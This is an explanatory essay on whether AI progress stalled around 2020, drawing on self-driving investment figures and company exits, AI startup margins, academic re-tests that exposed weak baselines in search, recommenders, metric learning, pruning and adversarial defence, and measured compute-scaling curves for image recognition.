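Starsky published a technical document on its approach to safety in December 2018 and pitched it to a reporter, who wrote mostly about the remote driving. Investors were more impressed by rivals whose trucks could sometimes change lanes on their own. Seltz-Axmacher complained that investors couldn't see the work of finding and fixing failures, because they had no way to check his figures and didn't know how hard an unmanned run was.

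A company that spends a year raising reliability from 99% to 99.99% has no new features to demonstrate at the end of it, so investors who count features will think it has stalled. Some of the disappointment with AI in 2020 could have come from people tracking new features rather than reliability.

Seltz-Axmacher had a personal stake in the view that AI had stalled. If full autonomy was decades away, Starsky had been right to rely on remote drivers, and investors had been wrong to prefer its rivals. He said, perhaps sincerely, that he would love to be wrong.

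Brad Templeton had advised Starsky before it started operating. In *Starsky Robotics is very open about why their robotruck company died* (2020), he listed the founder's reasons, of which only the first is about AI. They were that deep learning hadn't lived up to the hype, what venture capitalists wanted, how strange the trucking industry is, and how little people valued safety. Seltz-Axmacher also thought nobody else would succeed soon. That doesn't follow from Starsky's failure, and Templeton discussed it in a separate article for Forbes. Mike Ramsey, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, doubted Starsky's design. He told Transport Topics that remote driving suited mines, logging sites and construction, but probably not long-haul trucks, where a delayed or broken signal could be dangerous.

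### What the industry spent

Seltz-Axmacher told Heavy Duty Trucking that people had spent at least $70 billion on self-driving over ten years without solving its hard problems. Ramsey put the total at about $100 billion. These totals seem to show terrible returns, but that depends heavily on what they include.

In 2017 the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, published one of the first public counts of this investment, *Gauging investment in self-driving cars*. It covered more than 160 deals announced between August 2014 and June 2017, worth nearly $80 billion in total. More than half of that was the chipmaker Qualcomm's planned $47 billion purchase of another chipmaker, NXP, as Ausick (2017) pointed out in *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years*. Qualcomm (2018) called off the purchase in July 2018 and agreed to pay NXP a $2 billion termination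 fee, so most of the money Brookings counted never paid for any engineering.

The next largest item was Intel's $15.3 billion purchase of Mobileye. Intel did complete that deal, but Mobileye was an existing company, and much of its business was driver assistance. Without these two deals, the total falls to about $18 billion, which still includes General Motors' $500 million investment in the ride-hailing company Lyft.

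The Brookings count is also incomplete because companies don't have to publish what they spend on self-driving, and the researchers searched only English-language sources. Ausick estimates that Alphabet spent $1.1 billion on the technology between 2009 and 2015, and says even this is probably low. Since the $80 billion includes acquisitions but omits undisclosed research budgets, no one knows whether it overstates or understates development effort overall.

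Efrati's *Money Pit* reports that 30 companies had spent at least $16 billion over a few years developing fully self-driving cars, with little or no revenue. The Friday Forward's *Self-driving cars are expensive* (2020), which summarises his reporting, adds that Waymo, Uber and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise accounted for half of that spending. Apple, Baidu, Ford and Toyota accounted for most of the rest. The other 23 companies together spent very little of the total, so the typical developer's experience is weak evidence of what large budgets could achieve.

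Later totals vary even more. In 2023 Casado and Wang cited an estimate of $75 billion for investment in the technology. Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #22* repeated a Bloomberg estimate of $100 billion, based on a report by the consultancy McKinsey. The Daily Upside's *Crash Dummies* also cited McKinsey, but gave a figure of $200 billion by 2021. The last two figures can't both be totals for the same spending, and a writer's choice between them can double the apparent cost of progress.

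Even an exact total of the industry's spending would be a poor measure of returns, because the companies were repeating one another's work. Brookings cites a count of 263 startups working on parts of the problem. Seltz-Axmacher, speaking for his next company in Automation Alley's *Robots suck*, said that everyone in robotics ends up building nearly everything from scratch. Suppose ten companies each spend $100 million and reach the same reliability. If 90 more do the same the next year, the industry's total spending rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, but the best car is no better. Returns would seem to have collapsed on a chart of spending against the best result, although each company got the same reliability for its $100 million.

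### Who gave up and who kept paying

Several of the largest spenders on self-driving cars gave up. Uber sold its self-driving division to the startup Aurora in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Autocar links the wider slowdown in investment to that death, to the technology and its regulation taking longer than expected, and to doubts about whether drivers wanted the cars.

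Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in October 2022. Ford had committed $1 billion to it in 2017. Doug Field, who ran Ford's advanced product development, said building a robotaxi for a dense city was harder than putting a man on the moon (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*). Apple had reduced its investment in its car project by early 2020 and ended the project in 2024. It never published the project's cost.

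General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. An unsigned article, Physical AI Benchmark Series' *AV Financial Sustainability* (2026), puts the cost to GM at more than $10 billion. GM said its reasons were the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition among robotaxi companies. The second reason weakens the case for treating Cruise as proof that the technology had stalled, because a company may leave a market when its rivals' cars are working.

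Field's remark is better evidence of difficulty, but it doesn't show how the difficulty was changing. A manager would give the same explanation if each extra nine of reliability cost $1 billion and the company needed four more, or if each cost ten times as much as the last. The date also matters, because interest rates rose and technology shares fell generally in 2022. That October, Claims Journal (2022) reported that Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst who had once placed a huge value on a future Tesla ride service, now thought autonomy could take 10 or 20 years. Investors had become less willing to wait that long for profits, so an engineering plan that looked affordable in 2021 could look hopeless a year later even if the engineering hadn't changed.

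Lists of failed companies can also mislead. In *I lost my license*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, shared a tally by another sceptic, Filip Piekniewski. It showed that after about $100 billion of investment, six companies were out of business and three were struggling, with Tesla, Waymo and Aurora among those left. But most startups fail in any industry, and when many companies compete to build the same thing, most will fail even if it gets built. ABI Research's *Argo.ai Is a Canary in the Coal Mine for "Robotaxi or Bust"* saw little to worry about when badly run or poorly funded startups closed, but treated Argo's closure as more worrying because two large carmakers had backed it.

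Waymo announced its first outside funding, $2.25 billion, in March 2020, the month Starsky closed, and soon extended the round to about $3 billion. It raised another $2.5 billion in 2021, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026, for a total of about $27 billion. Seltz-Axmacher had predicted that companies relying on AI decision makers would lose momentum over two years, and that a few years of almost no investment would follow. He was partly right about the first few years, when share prices fell and Waymo went more than three years without a new round, but he was badly wrong about Waymo after that.

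Waymo's growing funding rounds show that investors who could inspect the company's records thought further spending was worthwhile, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each improvement had become unaffordable. The rounds don't show that Waymo's returns to effort were good. The company was by then running a commercial service in several cities, and much of the money buys cars, depots and staff, so the size of a round doesn't measure how much work the latest tenfold cut in the failure rate took.

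Anthony Levandowski, an engineer and early member of Google's self-driving project, said it would be hard to find another industry that had spent so much on research and delivered so little, according to The Week's *Tech leaders promised we'd be riding in driverless vehicles by now*. He too had a stake, because his new company was automating trucks on industrial sites, a business he had promoted as more realistic. When The Week published his remark in March 2024, people could hail driverless cars in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Wuhan.

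### Costs at other AI companies

Self-driving cars are an extreme case, because one mistake can kill someone. In *The New Business of AI*, Casado and Bornstein (2020), two partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that much more ordinary AI companies had the same problem. They reported that these companies often had gross margins of 50% to 60%, meaning that 40% to 50% of revenue went on the direct costs of serving customers. Comparable companies selling software by subscription had margins of 60% to 80% or more.

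One reason was computing, which often took a quarter or more of revenue. Another was staff, since many companies spent up to 10% to 15% of revenue on cleaning and labelling data, and some kept people to handle cases that the software couldn't. New customers also brought new edge cases. Two carmakers that wanted software to spot defects might need quite different training data just because their cameras were in different places. In the products that Casado and Bornstein examined, as much as 40% to 50% of what the software was supposed to do could lie in the long tail of edge cases.

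Low margins don't by themselves show diminishing returns. A company could pay the same amount to serve every customer, improve its software at a steady rate, and still have a low margin. Casado and Bornstein addressed returns in *Taming the Tail*, published that August, where they wrote that developers may at some point need ten times more data for a twofold "subjective improvement". They called this relationship exponential, but if it continued at the same rate it would be a power law. If "twofold" means half as many failures, the exponent a is about 0.3 and each nine takes roughly 2,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times in the long-tail model with s = 2. But the improvement is "subjective", and a user's impression that a product is twice as good isn't a measure of its failure rate.

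Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and in the firms that supply them, so it had an interest in how people valued both. An investor gains from persuading founders to control their costs or accept lower valuations, but loses if other buyers start to doubt the companies it already owns. A larger weakness is that the margin figures for AI companies came from interviews with several founders, and the firm says it hasn't independently verified information from third parties. Casado and Bornstein showed that some categories are far rarer than others in several public research datasets, which supports the existence of a long tail but not their estimates of what it costs. Starsky's account describes the same mechanism and comes from outside the firm's interviews, but it has no comparable measurements either.

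*Taming the Tail* also gives examples of companies that avoided some of the cost. Cloudflare, which protects websites, had trouble detecting automated visitors with a single model because "bot" covered hundreds of different things. Its engineers sorted them into six or seven groups and trained a model for each. The system then covered a meaningful part of the internet with margins like those of ordinary software. Another team replaced seven separate models for writing product descriptions with one that shared most of its parts, which was twice as accurate and cheaper to run. In both cases the engineers changed how they divided up the problem, and a curve fitted to the old method's results would not have predicted the improvement.

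By 2023 the firm had become much more optimistic. Casado and Wang illustrated the old difficulty with an imaginary cherry-picking robot that costs $20 million to build at 80% accuracy, $200 million at 90% and $1 billion at 95%. Each extra percentage point costs $18 million on the way to 90% and $160 million on the way to 95%. The increase looks less alarming when measured by error rate, because the first halving multiplies the cost by ten and the second by only five. These figures are invented, so they can't show how costs rise in practice.

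Casado and Wang thought that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, had better economics. They estimated that a model could make an image for about a tenth of a cent, while a designer would charge at least $100. Much of this advantage came from choosing tasks where mistakes matter less. There is often no single correct picture, and programmers who use AI to write code can correct it themselves, so the company doesn't have to pay its own staff to handle rare situations. Their argument therefore didn't show that these situations had become cheaper to learn. They still used self-driving cars as their main example of the old problem, although they expected the cars to have better economics than human drivers soon.

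## Re-tests of published methods: the 2020 report that some AI fields had stalled

Several groups of academic researchers found that some published improvements in AI didn't exist. The journalist Matthew Hutson reported on their work in *Science* on 29 May 2020, under the headline "Core progress in AI has stalled in some fields". The online headline was "Eye-catching advances in some AI fields are not real".

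Hutson drew on studies in which researchers re-tested published methods under equal conditions to see whether the newer ones were better. The studies covered five narrow techniques: removing unneeded connections from neural networks, ranking search results, recommending products, judging how similar two images are, and protecting image classifiers from deliberately altered pictures. Hutson didn't claim that AI as a whole had stalled, and this evidence could not have shown that. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* repeated his phrase, including its limit to some fields, and gave search and product recommendation as examples.

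These studies examined whether years of research by many people had produced better results. None of them measured what companies spent, so they can't confirm what Starsky or its investors said about money.

### Weak baselines

In a typical paper from one of these fields, researchers propose a new method, run it on a public dataset and report a higher score than that of an older method, called the baseline. The reported gain depends on how well they ran the baseline as well as on how good the new method is.

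Some of the best evidence comes from search. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, looked at 14 years of results on Robust04, a collection of news articles with 249 search topics and human judgements of which articles are relevant to each. The usual score is average precision. To calculate it for one topic, a researcher goes down the system's ranked list, records the share of articles so far that are relevant each time a relevant one appears, and averages those shares, counting zero for any relevant article the system missed. The final score is the mean over all topics, and a perfect system would score 1.

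Yang and colleagues searched eleven conferences and journals for papers from 2005 to 2018 and found 109 with usable scores, 18 of them on neural methods. They found no upward trend in the scores. The best score, 0.3686, came from a 2009 paper, and only six of the 109 papers beat the best entry in the original 2004 competition, which scored 0.333. A third of the papers used a baseline worse than the median 2004 entry. In 60% of the papers, even the best result was worse than an old method called RM3 with its default settings. RM3 adds words to a query from the articles that rank highest on a first search, then searches again.

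The unavoidable flattening of accuracy curves near 100% doesn't explain this result, because 0.37 is far from the maximum of 1. But the comparison is harsher than it looks, because some of the papers were about speed or other matters and weren't trying to set a record. The 2009 record also came from merging the rankings of several search systems, which is a tough standard for a single new model.

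One of the neural models, DRMM, shows how a weak baseline creates the appearance of progress. Its inventors reported an average precision of 0.279, against 0.255 for a standard method that scores articles by the query words they contain, a gain of 0.024, or about 9%. But when Yang and colleagues added RM3 to the standard method and searched for the settings that worked best, it scored 0.303, which is 0.024 higher than DRMM's published score.

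DRMM did improve on the tuned old method. When Yang and colleagues used it to re-rank the articles that method had found, the score rose from 0.303 to 0.315, a statistically significant gain about half the size of the published one. None of the four other neural models they tested in the same way brought a significant improvement.

A field that accepts weak baselines can report gains for years without making progress. Suppose ten papers each add a different idea to the method that scored 0.255, and each gains 0.024. If the ideas all exploit the same clue about which articles are relevant, a system combining them may score hardly better than the best of the ten, far below the score of about 0.495 it would reach if the gains added up. Armstrong and colleagues found in 2009 that search researchers often used weak baselines, and presented evidence that many of the resulting gains didn't add up.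 According to Yang and colleagues, the field still hadn't heeded this warning ten years later.

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on what people have liked before, had the same problem. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers that proposed neural recommenders at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They asked the papers' authors for any missing code and data, waited 30 days, and could reproduce the results of only seven papers. They compared those seven with simple older methods, mostly ones that look for similar users or items, and tuned each older method by trying 35 combinations of settings.

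Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural systems. In one case, the researchers hid one item that each user had chosen and checked whether the system would put it among its top five suggestions. The neural system did so for 42% of users, while a list of the most popular items, the same for everybody, did so for 54%. The neural system's inventors hadn't compared it with such a list.

The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat all the simple methods by 10% to 20%. Its advantage over a more sophisticated linear method from 2011 was much smaller and depended on the measure. On the Netflix dataset, for example, its top 20 included about 3% more of the relevant films, but the two methods were practically equal on another common measure.

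Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call the result "phantom progress" and trace how it spreads. Later papers used one of the six methods, neural collaborative filtering, as a state-of-the-art baseline. On one dataset, simple methods outperformed it. On another, it clearly beat the simple methods but lost to the 2011 linear method. A new neural recommender could therefore beat neural collaborative filtering and still be no better than methods available in 2011.

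A weak baseline can also spread by citation, without anyone running it again. Metric learning means training a network to place similar images close together and different images far apart, so that a search for one picture of a car finds others of the same model. Researchers in this field mostly invent new loss functions, which are formulas that tell the network how badly it is doing. One of the oldest, the contrastive loss of 2006, is

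loss = max(0, d₁ − m₁) + max(0, m₂ − d₂)

where d₁ is the distance between two images of the same class, d₂ is the distance between two images of different classes, and m₁ and m₂ are thresholds. The network pays a penalty if similar images are further apart than m₁ or different ones are closer than m₂.

According to *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020), papers on newer losses often reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss. Some of the low scores for the contrastive loss seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only N/2 pairs from each batch of N images. With a batch of 32 images, that is 16 of 496 possible pairs. The 2016 paper also set a threshold in another old loss to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers copied the scores.

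### Unequal conditions and the test set

Even a carefully run baseline can lose unfairly if the new method has other advantages. Musgrave and colleagues describe a widely cited 2017 metric-learning paper that claimed huge gains. It used a network called ResNet50, while the methods it was compared with used an older one, GoogLeNet. Both networks were already trained on ordinary image classification. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 picks a car of the right model as the closest match 43.5% of the time, and GoogLeNet only 33.9%, so much of the gain probably came from the choice of network. The code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which the paper doesn't mention. According to a comment in the code, this improved results by about two percentage points on one dataset.

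The largest effect of this kind came from when researchers stopped training. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The main defence, adversarial training, solves this problem:

minimise over θ: Σ max over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)

For each training image, an attack searches for the small change that most increases the network's loss, and training then adjusts the network's parameters so that it labels the changed image correctly. The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random change, takes several steps in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step trims the change to the permitted size. In the common test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the attack may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The robust error is the share of test images that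 the network gets wrong under attack.

By 2020, researchers regarded several newer methods as substantially better than plain PGD training. One of the best known, TRADES, had reported a robust error of 43.4%. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks with both methods and recorded the error throughout:

| Method | Robust error at the best point in training | Robust error at the end of training |
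|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 44.1% | 50.6% |

Within either column, the two methods have nearly the same error. Small changes in how the attack works can shift these figures by about a point. But if the older method's figure is taken from the right-hand column and the newer method's from the left, the newer method appears to reduce error by about seven percentage points. TRADES's published result relied on a network saved partway through training.

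Researchers understandably missed this because longer training usually does no harm in ordinary image classification, so they train for as long as they can. But in adversarial training, the network keeps improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones. Rice and colleagues found that robust error on ImageNet rose from 62.7% to 85.5% as training continued. They concluded that plain PGD training, stopped early, could match virtually all of the recent gains from newer algorithms.

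Researchers also have to decide when to stop training. If they look at the test images to choose the best moment, the test score is no longer a fair estimate of how the network would do on new images. The proper procedure is to set aside some of the training data, called a validation set, and use it for every choice. Musgrave and colleagues found that in most metric-learning papers, researchers had no validation set and chose their settings by looking at test results. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found in the code of two neural recommenders that the inventors had chosen the length of training the same way.

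Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a method on the same 1,000 images, and each version would be right 70% of the time in the long run. Chance alone would typically shift each version's score by about 1.4 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the best of the 20 would on average be about 2.7 points too high. If the team compared that score with a single run of an equally accurate baseline, it would seem to have found an improvement of nearly three points. In practice the versions would tend to fail on the same images, so the effect would be smaller. But many of the gains in metric learning were only a few points, and most papers gave no margin of error.

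Using the test set to decide when to stop training doesn't always do much harm. When Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images instead, a smaller network had a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they used the test images. Stopping only one of two methods early distorted the comparison far more.

A recommender called SpectralCF beat the best simple method by 50% on the data its inventors had shared. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that popular films were far more dominant in the shared test set than they would be in a random split. When they split the data at random, as described in the SpectralCF paper, SpectralCF did slightly worse than a list of the most popular films on most measures. The inventors didn't explain the difference when asked.

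### What was left under equal conditions

Musgrave and colleagues ran the most thorough re-test of the group. They took 14 metric-learning methods, two from 2006 and twelve from 2016 to 2019, and gave them all the same network, image processing and batch size. They tuned each method with 50 rounds of automatic search, using only validation data, and then trained it ten times. The table gives the share of test images whose closest match was of the right class:

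| Dataset | No metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the twelve newer methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200) | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars (Cars196) | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Online products (SOP) | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Hutson's online headline is slightly too strong for these figures. On birds, the 2006 loss was at least as good as any of the newer ones, but the best newer method made about 21% fewer mistakes on cars and about 11% fewer on products. The confidence intervals are far too narrow for those differences to be noise. On the scale of nines, though, the improvement on cars is only about 0.1 of a nine in more than a decade, while training with the 2006 loss gained nearly half a nine over no metric learning. Picking the best of twelve also makes the newer methods look somewhat better than they are.

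The two loss functions that scored highest on the car and product datasets came from face recognition. Metric-learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons, although nothing in them is specific to faces. Some of the progress had therefore been made in face recognition, and metric-learning papers didn't show it.

Testing every method under the same conditions can still be unfair. Fixing the batch size at 32, for example, puts methods that need large batches at a disadvantage. FastAP, one of the newer methods, came last or nearly last in several of the tests, but it caught up with the others on the bird images when Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 256. The other results hardly changed.

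The evidence of a stall is weakest for pruning, the removal of unneeded connections from a neural network. People usually prune a network by training it, scoring each connection, removing those with the lowest scores, and training the rest a little more to recover the lost accuracy. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected 81 papers to find out which method was best, but couldn't tell because so few of the papers had tested the same thing. More than a quarter didn't compare their method with any other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. The 81 papers used 195 different combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers.

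Measurements were also inconsistent. Papers gave figures from 371 million to 1.5 billion for the number of operations in the same unpruned network, so comparing counts from different papers could show a fourfold reduction even if no connections had been removed. Many of the reported differences in accuracy were well under one percentage point. When Blalock and colleagues pruned hundreds of networks themselves, they found one setting in which accuracy was 88% on one run and 61% on another, only because the training examples were in a different random order.

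*Running Fast, Standing Still*, a summary of Hutson's report for people who work in machine learning, says that pruning techniques hadn't improved in a decade. Blalock and colleagues drew the weaker conclusion that nobody could tell how much the techniques had improved. In the results they could compare, later methods didn't consistently beat earlier ones, which is some evidence against large gains. But they had no doubt that pruning works, since many methods shrink a network considerably with little or no loss of accuracy.

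### How AI could improve while these fields stalled

All of these re-tests give the old method the benefit of later improvements to the rest of the system. Musgrave and colleagues ran the 2006 loss function on a modern network that had already learned from the large ImageNet collection. Nobody could have reached 82% on the car images with that loss in 2006, because neither the network nor ImageNet existed. The re-test holds both fixed to isolate what the newer losses contribute. It therefore can't detect progress that came from better networks, more data or more computing power, which produced much of the gain in AI in those years.

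Musgrave and colleagues write that face verification and recognising the same person in different images had both become more accurate, largely because of modern neural networks, with some help from new losses. In a rough comparison based on their figures, replacing GoogLeNet with the network they used for their own tests raises the starting score on cars by 13 percentage points, whereas replacing the 2006 loss with the best newer one raises the final score by less than four. The 13-point gap would probably shrink after metric learning, since training helps weak networks too, but it is large for something that metric-learning papers often treated as a detail.

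Similarly, Blalock and colleagues found from published results that switching to a better network design generally helped more than pruning the old one. An engineer who wanted a faster image classifier in 2019 could have done better by using a newer design than by applying ten years of pruning research to an older one.

In the adversarial-defence study, Rice and colleagues tried several well-known techniques for preventing a network from learning its training images too closely, but none of them improved much on stopping early. Larger networks did have lower robust error, as did a network that trained on 500,000 extra images, for which an ordinary classifier had guessed the labels. Combined with early stopping, the extra images reduced the error from 46.7% to 40.2%. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the network needed about eleven times as many images to make 14% fewer mistakes.

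The data available to academics may also have limited how well neural methods performed. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues note that recommender researchers in 2019 commonly used datasets with a few hundred thousand ratings, although the Netflix Prize, a competition that ended in 2009, had used one with 100 million. In search, Yang and colleagues note that Robust04 has no records of what people clicked on, which large companies have in abundance, and they didn't dispute that neural methods work well with that much data. A method can fail to beat a simpler one on a small public dataset and still be the better choice for a company with a billion clicks. These studies can't show how often that was true, because the companies' data was private.

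### What the research effort bought

If better networks and more data explain the gains, the thousands of hours spent on new loss functions and recommenders contributed very little. On Robust04, more than a hundred papers produced almost no improvement by the field's own measure. The opposite reading of the re-tests is therefore that AI was advancing because of one or two inputs while a great deal of skilled work produced almost nothing, and that progress would slow if those inputs became too expensive.

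There are at least two explanations for such poor returns. The first is that the good ideas were already taken. Zico Kolter, the senior member of the adversarial-defence team, took roughly this view of his own field. He told Hutson that PGD was simply the right algorithm, and that people were looking for overly complicated alternatives to the obvious thing. *Running Fast, Standing Still* mentions two other cases that fit his view. In a 2018 study, the original version of generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, did as well as its successors when it had more computing power for tuning. LSTM, a 1997 design for handling text, overtook newer rivals on language tests once researchers had adjusted its settings.

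If Kolter was right, the lack of later progress was not a sign of incompetence. But even with "the right algorithm," the network still misclassified more than 40% of attacked images, so the problem was far from solved. Further gains would have to come from more data, larger networks, or a different way of posing the problem.

The second explanation is that researchers couldn't tell which ideas were good. With weak baselines and mismatched tests, a useless method and a useful one both show a gain of a few points, and later work is as likely to build on the useless one. Blalock and colleagues found people reinventing old methods without knowing it. A well-known 2015 pruning paper, for example, brought back a technique from 1989. If this explanation is right, the poor returns would come from bad measurement, and a field could raise them with little effort by agreeing on common tests. Blalock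 and colleagues released a free software package, ShrinkBench, for this purpose.

The second explanation fits pruning and recommender systems better, where the re-testers found errors and missing comparisons nearly everywhere they looked. It fits metric learning less well. Once Musgrave and colleagues had corrected the errors, they could measure twelve newer methods precisely, and none was far ahead of the 2006 loss. With good measurement, researchers would have discovered this earlier and might have moved on to something else, but they wouldn't have had better loss functions.

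The samples are also small and selective. Researchers who re-test methods choose fields where they already suspect a problem, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could judge only the seven recommenders they managed to reproduce. If most new ideas fail and a few bring large gains, a re-test of five or ten methods will usually find failures, even in a healthy field.

### The same fields after the re-tests

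Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) reached a harsher conclusion about recommender research in a larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*. They reported that simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 neural recommenders they were able to reproduce, and that none of the 12 was consistently better than established non-neural methods that also learn from data. In the paper, last revised in January 2021, they wrote that common research practices had led the field to "a certain level of stagnation". The study covers the same years as the first, 2015 to 2018, so it strengthens the case about that period but can't show whether researchers later improved.

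The argument about pruning continued despite better software. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing? (2023)* takes up the fairness of comparisons again, three years after Blalock and colleagues recommended common tests. In metric learning, *Variance & Greediness (2026)*, which appeared in January 2026, still compares loss functions side by side and cites the re-test by Musgrave and colleagues. The continued comparisons suggest that no loss function has clearly beaten the rest.

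Search changed much more. According to the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking (2020)*, a second re-test with more neural methods and completely different software first reached the same result as Yang and colleagues. But both re-tests concerned models that had to learn mainly from the small public datasets. Yang and colleagues mention a 2019 paper by MacAvaney and colleagues that they had to leave out of their count because it didn't report average precision. MacAvaney and colleagues had started with a language network that had already learned from a vast amount of other text, and then trained it further to rank search results. Their method scored 0.538 on a measure that gives most credit for relevant articles near the top of the first 20 results. The tuned old method scored 0.451 on the same measure, and DRMM had raised that only to 0.472.

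## What measured curves of computing power and data show

The re-tests did not show how much improvement came from larger networks, more data and more computing power. Other researchers have measured this directly for image recognition, language and driving. Most of their curves show steeply diminishing returns, but performance can keep improving for years if the inputs grow fast enough or somebody finds a better method.

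### What fewer mistakes cost in image recognition

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues reviewed 1,058 papers on image recognition, object detection, question answering, translation and finding names in text to learn how performance in each area had depended on computing power. Many of the papers didn't report how much computing power was used, so the fitted curves are based on far fewer models.

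The most data came from ImageNet. When Thompson and colleagues plotted each model's error rate against its computing, with both on logarithmic scales, the best straight line had a slope of −0.11:

error rate ∝ computing^(−0.11)

This is a power law with a very small exponent, so the computing needed grows as the ninth power of 1/error. Halving the error takes 2⁹, or about 500, times as much computing, and cutting it tenfold, which adds a nine of reliability, takes a billion times as much. The long-tail model with s = 2 needs only 100 times as much data to add a nine. The estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for halving the error runs from about 130 to about 15,000 times as much computing, and computing explained only 43% of the variation in performance.

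Thompson and colleagues think deep learning needs so much computing power because it is flexible. They simulated a problem with 1,000 variables, of which only ten matter. A model given only those ten needs 15 examples, while a model given all 1,000 needs 1,500 to do as well. A standard technique for discarding irrelevant variables cuts the 1,500 to 175, but it reduces the computing needed by a much smaller proportion.

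Thompson and colleagues also used theory to estimate the minimum increase in computing power needed to halve prediction error. At best, error falls with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. If the network must always have more parameters than examples, it must grow fourfold too. The computing power needed for training depends on the number of examples multiplied by the size of the network, so it rises at least 16-fold. The measured increase on ImageNet was about 30 times that minimum, which they took as a sign that better methods could greatly reduce the computing power needed.

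They then extended the line to an error rate of 5%. The best ImageNet model had an error rate of 11.5% and cost about $1 million to train. Reaching 5% would take about 100,000 times as much computing and cost about $100 billion. The exponent of 9 would give only about 1,800 times as much computing. The higher figure fits an exponent of about 14, which they had obtained by measuring computing from the number of processors, their speed and their running time, instead of from the operations in the network. Two reasonable ways of measuring computing therefore gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 60. A different type of curve, in which computing grows exponentially with performance, fitted the data about as well and put the price of reaching 5% at $10¹⁹.

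Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to spend such sums. In a brief on the work, they used the projections to measure how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and said deep learning couldn't reach the targets on current trends.

### How the projections held up

The same researchers published a revised version in July 2022 with more papers and newer models. Its projections for the same targets were very different. All of the costs here are rounded to the nearest power of ten:

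| Target | Best error in 2020 version | Projected cost in 2020 version | Best error in 2022 version | Projected cost in 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (ImageNet), 5% error | 11.5% | $100 billion | 9.0% | $1 billion |
| Object detection (MS COCO), 30% error | 46.7% | $10¹⁵ | 38.7% | $1 million |
| Finding names in text (CoNLL), 2% error | 6.5% | $10³⁵ | 5.4% | $10²² |

The price that Thompson and colleagues projected for better object detection fell by a factor of a billion in two years. The first version of their paper found an exponent of around 50, which implies that cutting the error rate from 46.7% to 38.7% would take about 12,000 times as much computing. Researchers reached that error rate within two years, and Thompson and colleagues estimated that the best system then cost no more than the best one had in 2020. Their new curve had an exponent of 16, but it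 was fitted to only 20 models, so the new projection isn't reliable either.

The ImageNet estimate held up better. The revised exponent was about 12, and computing now explained 71% of the variation. By their calculation, halving the error takes more than 5,000 times as much computing. The estimated price of reaching a 5% error rate still fell a hundredfold, partly because the best models were already closer to the target and partly because the hardware-based exponent had dropped from about 14 to about 11.

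Thompson and colleagues added a defence of their method. A commenter in *[Preprint] The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), a discussion on the Alignment Forum, had harshly criticised the first version of their paper for ignoring earlier research on scaling. In most of that research, scientists train one family of networks at several sizes, and they sometimes find much better returns. For the NASNet family, halving the error takes only about 40 times as much computing.

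Thompson and colleagues reply that a steep curve can just mean that the small versions are bad. If NASNet scaled that well, a version as large as one of the biggest vision models would have an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record, and nobody has built one. They also point to EfficientNet, a family of models that was close to the best available at nearly every size. Its exponent almost exactly matches the whole field's. This is a good argument against extrapolating from NASNet. But a line through many teams' models mixes good and bad uses of computing, so it can't predict what a team with the best current method would get for ten times the money.

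Nobody seems to have reached 5% error on ImageNet's original labels. In May 2026, the top score on a third-party leaderboard, Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), was 91.0%, the same as the record in the revised paper four years earlier. On its face, this is the stagnation that Thompson and colleagues warned of.

The labels are a better explanation for much of it. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the test images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A program that named every picture correctly would score about 88%. The leading model scores 91%, so it must agree with a wrong label on at least 3% of the images, presumably because it has learned the labellers' habits. A further fall in this error rate could mean that a model had become better at repeating the labellers' mistakes.

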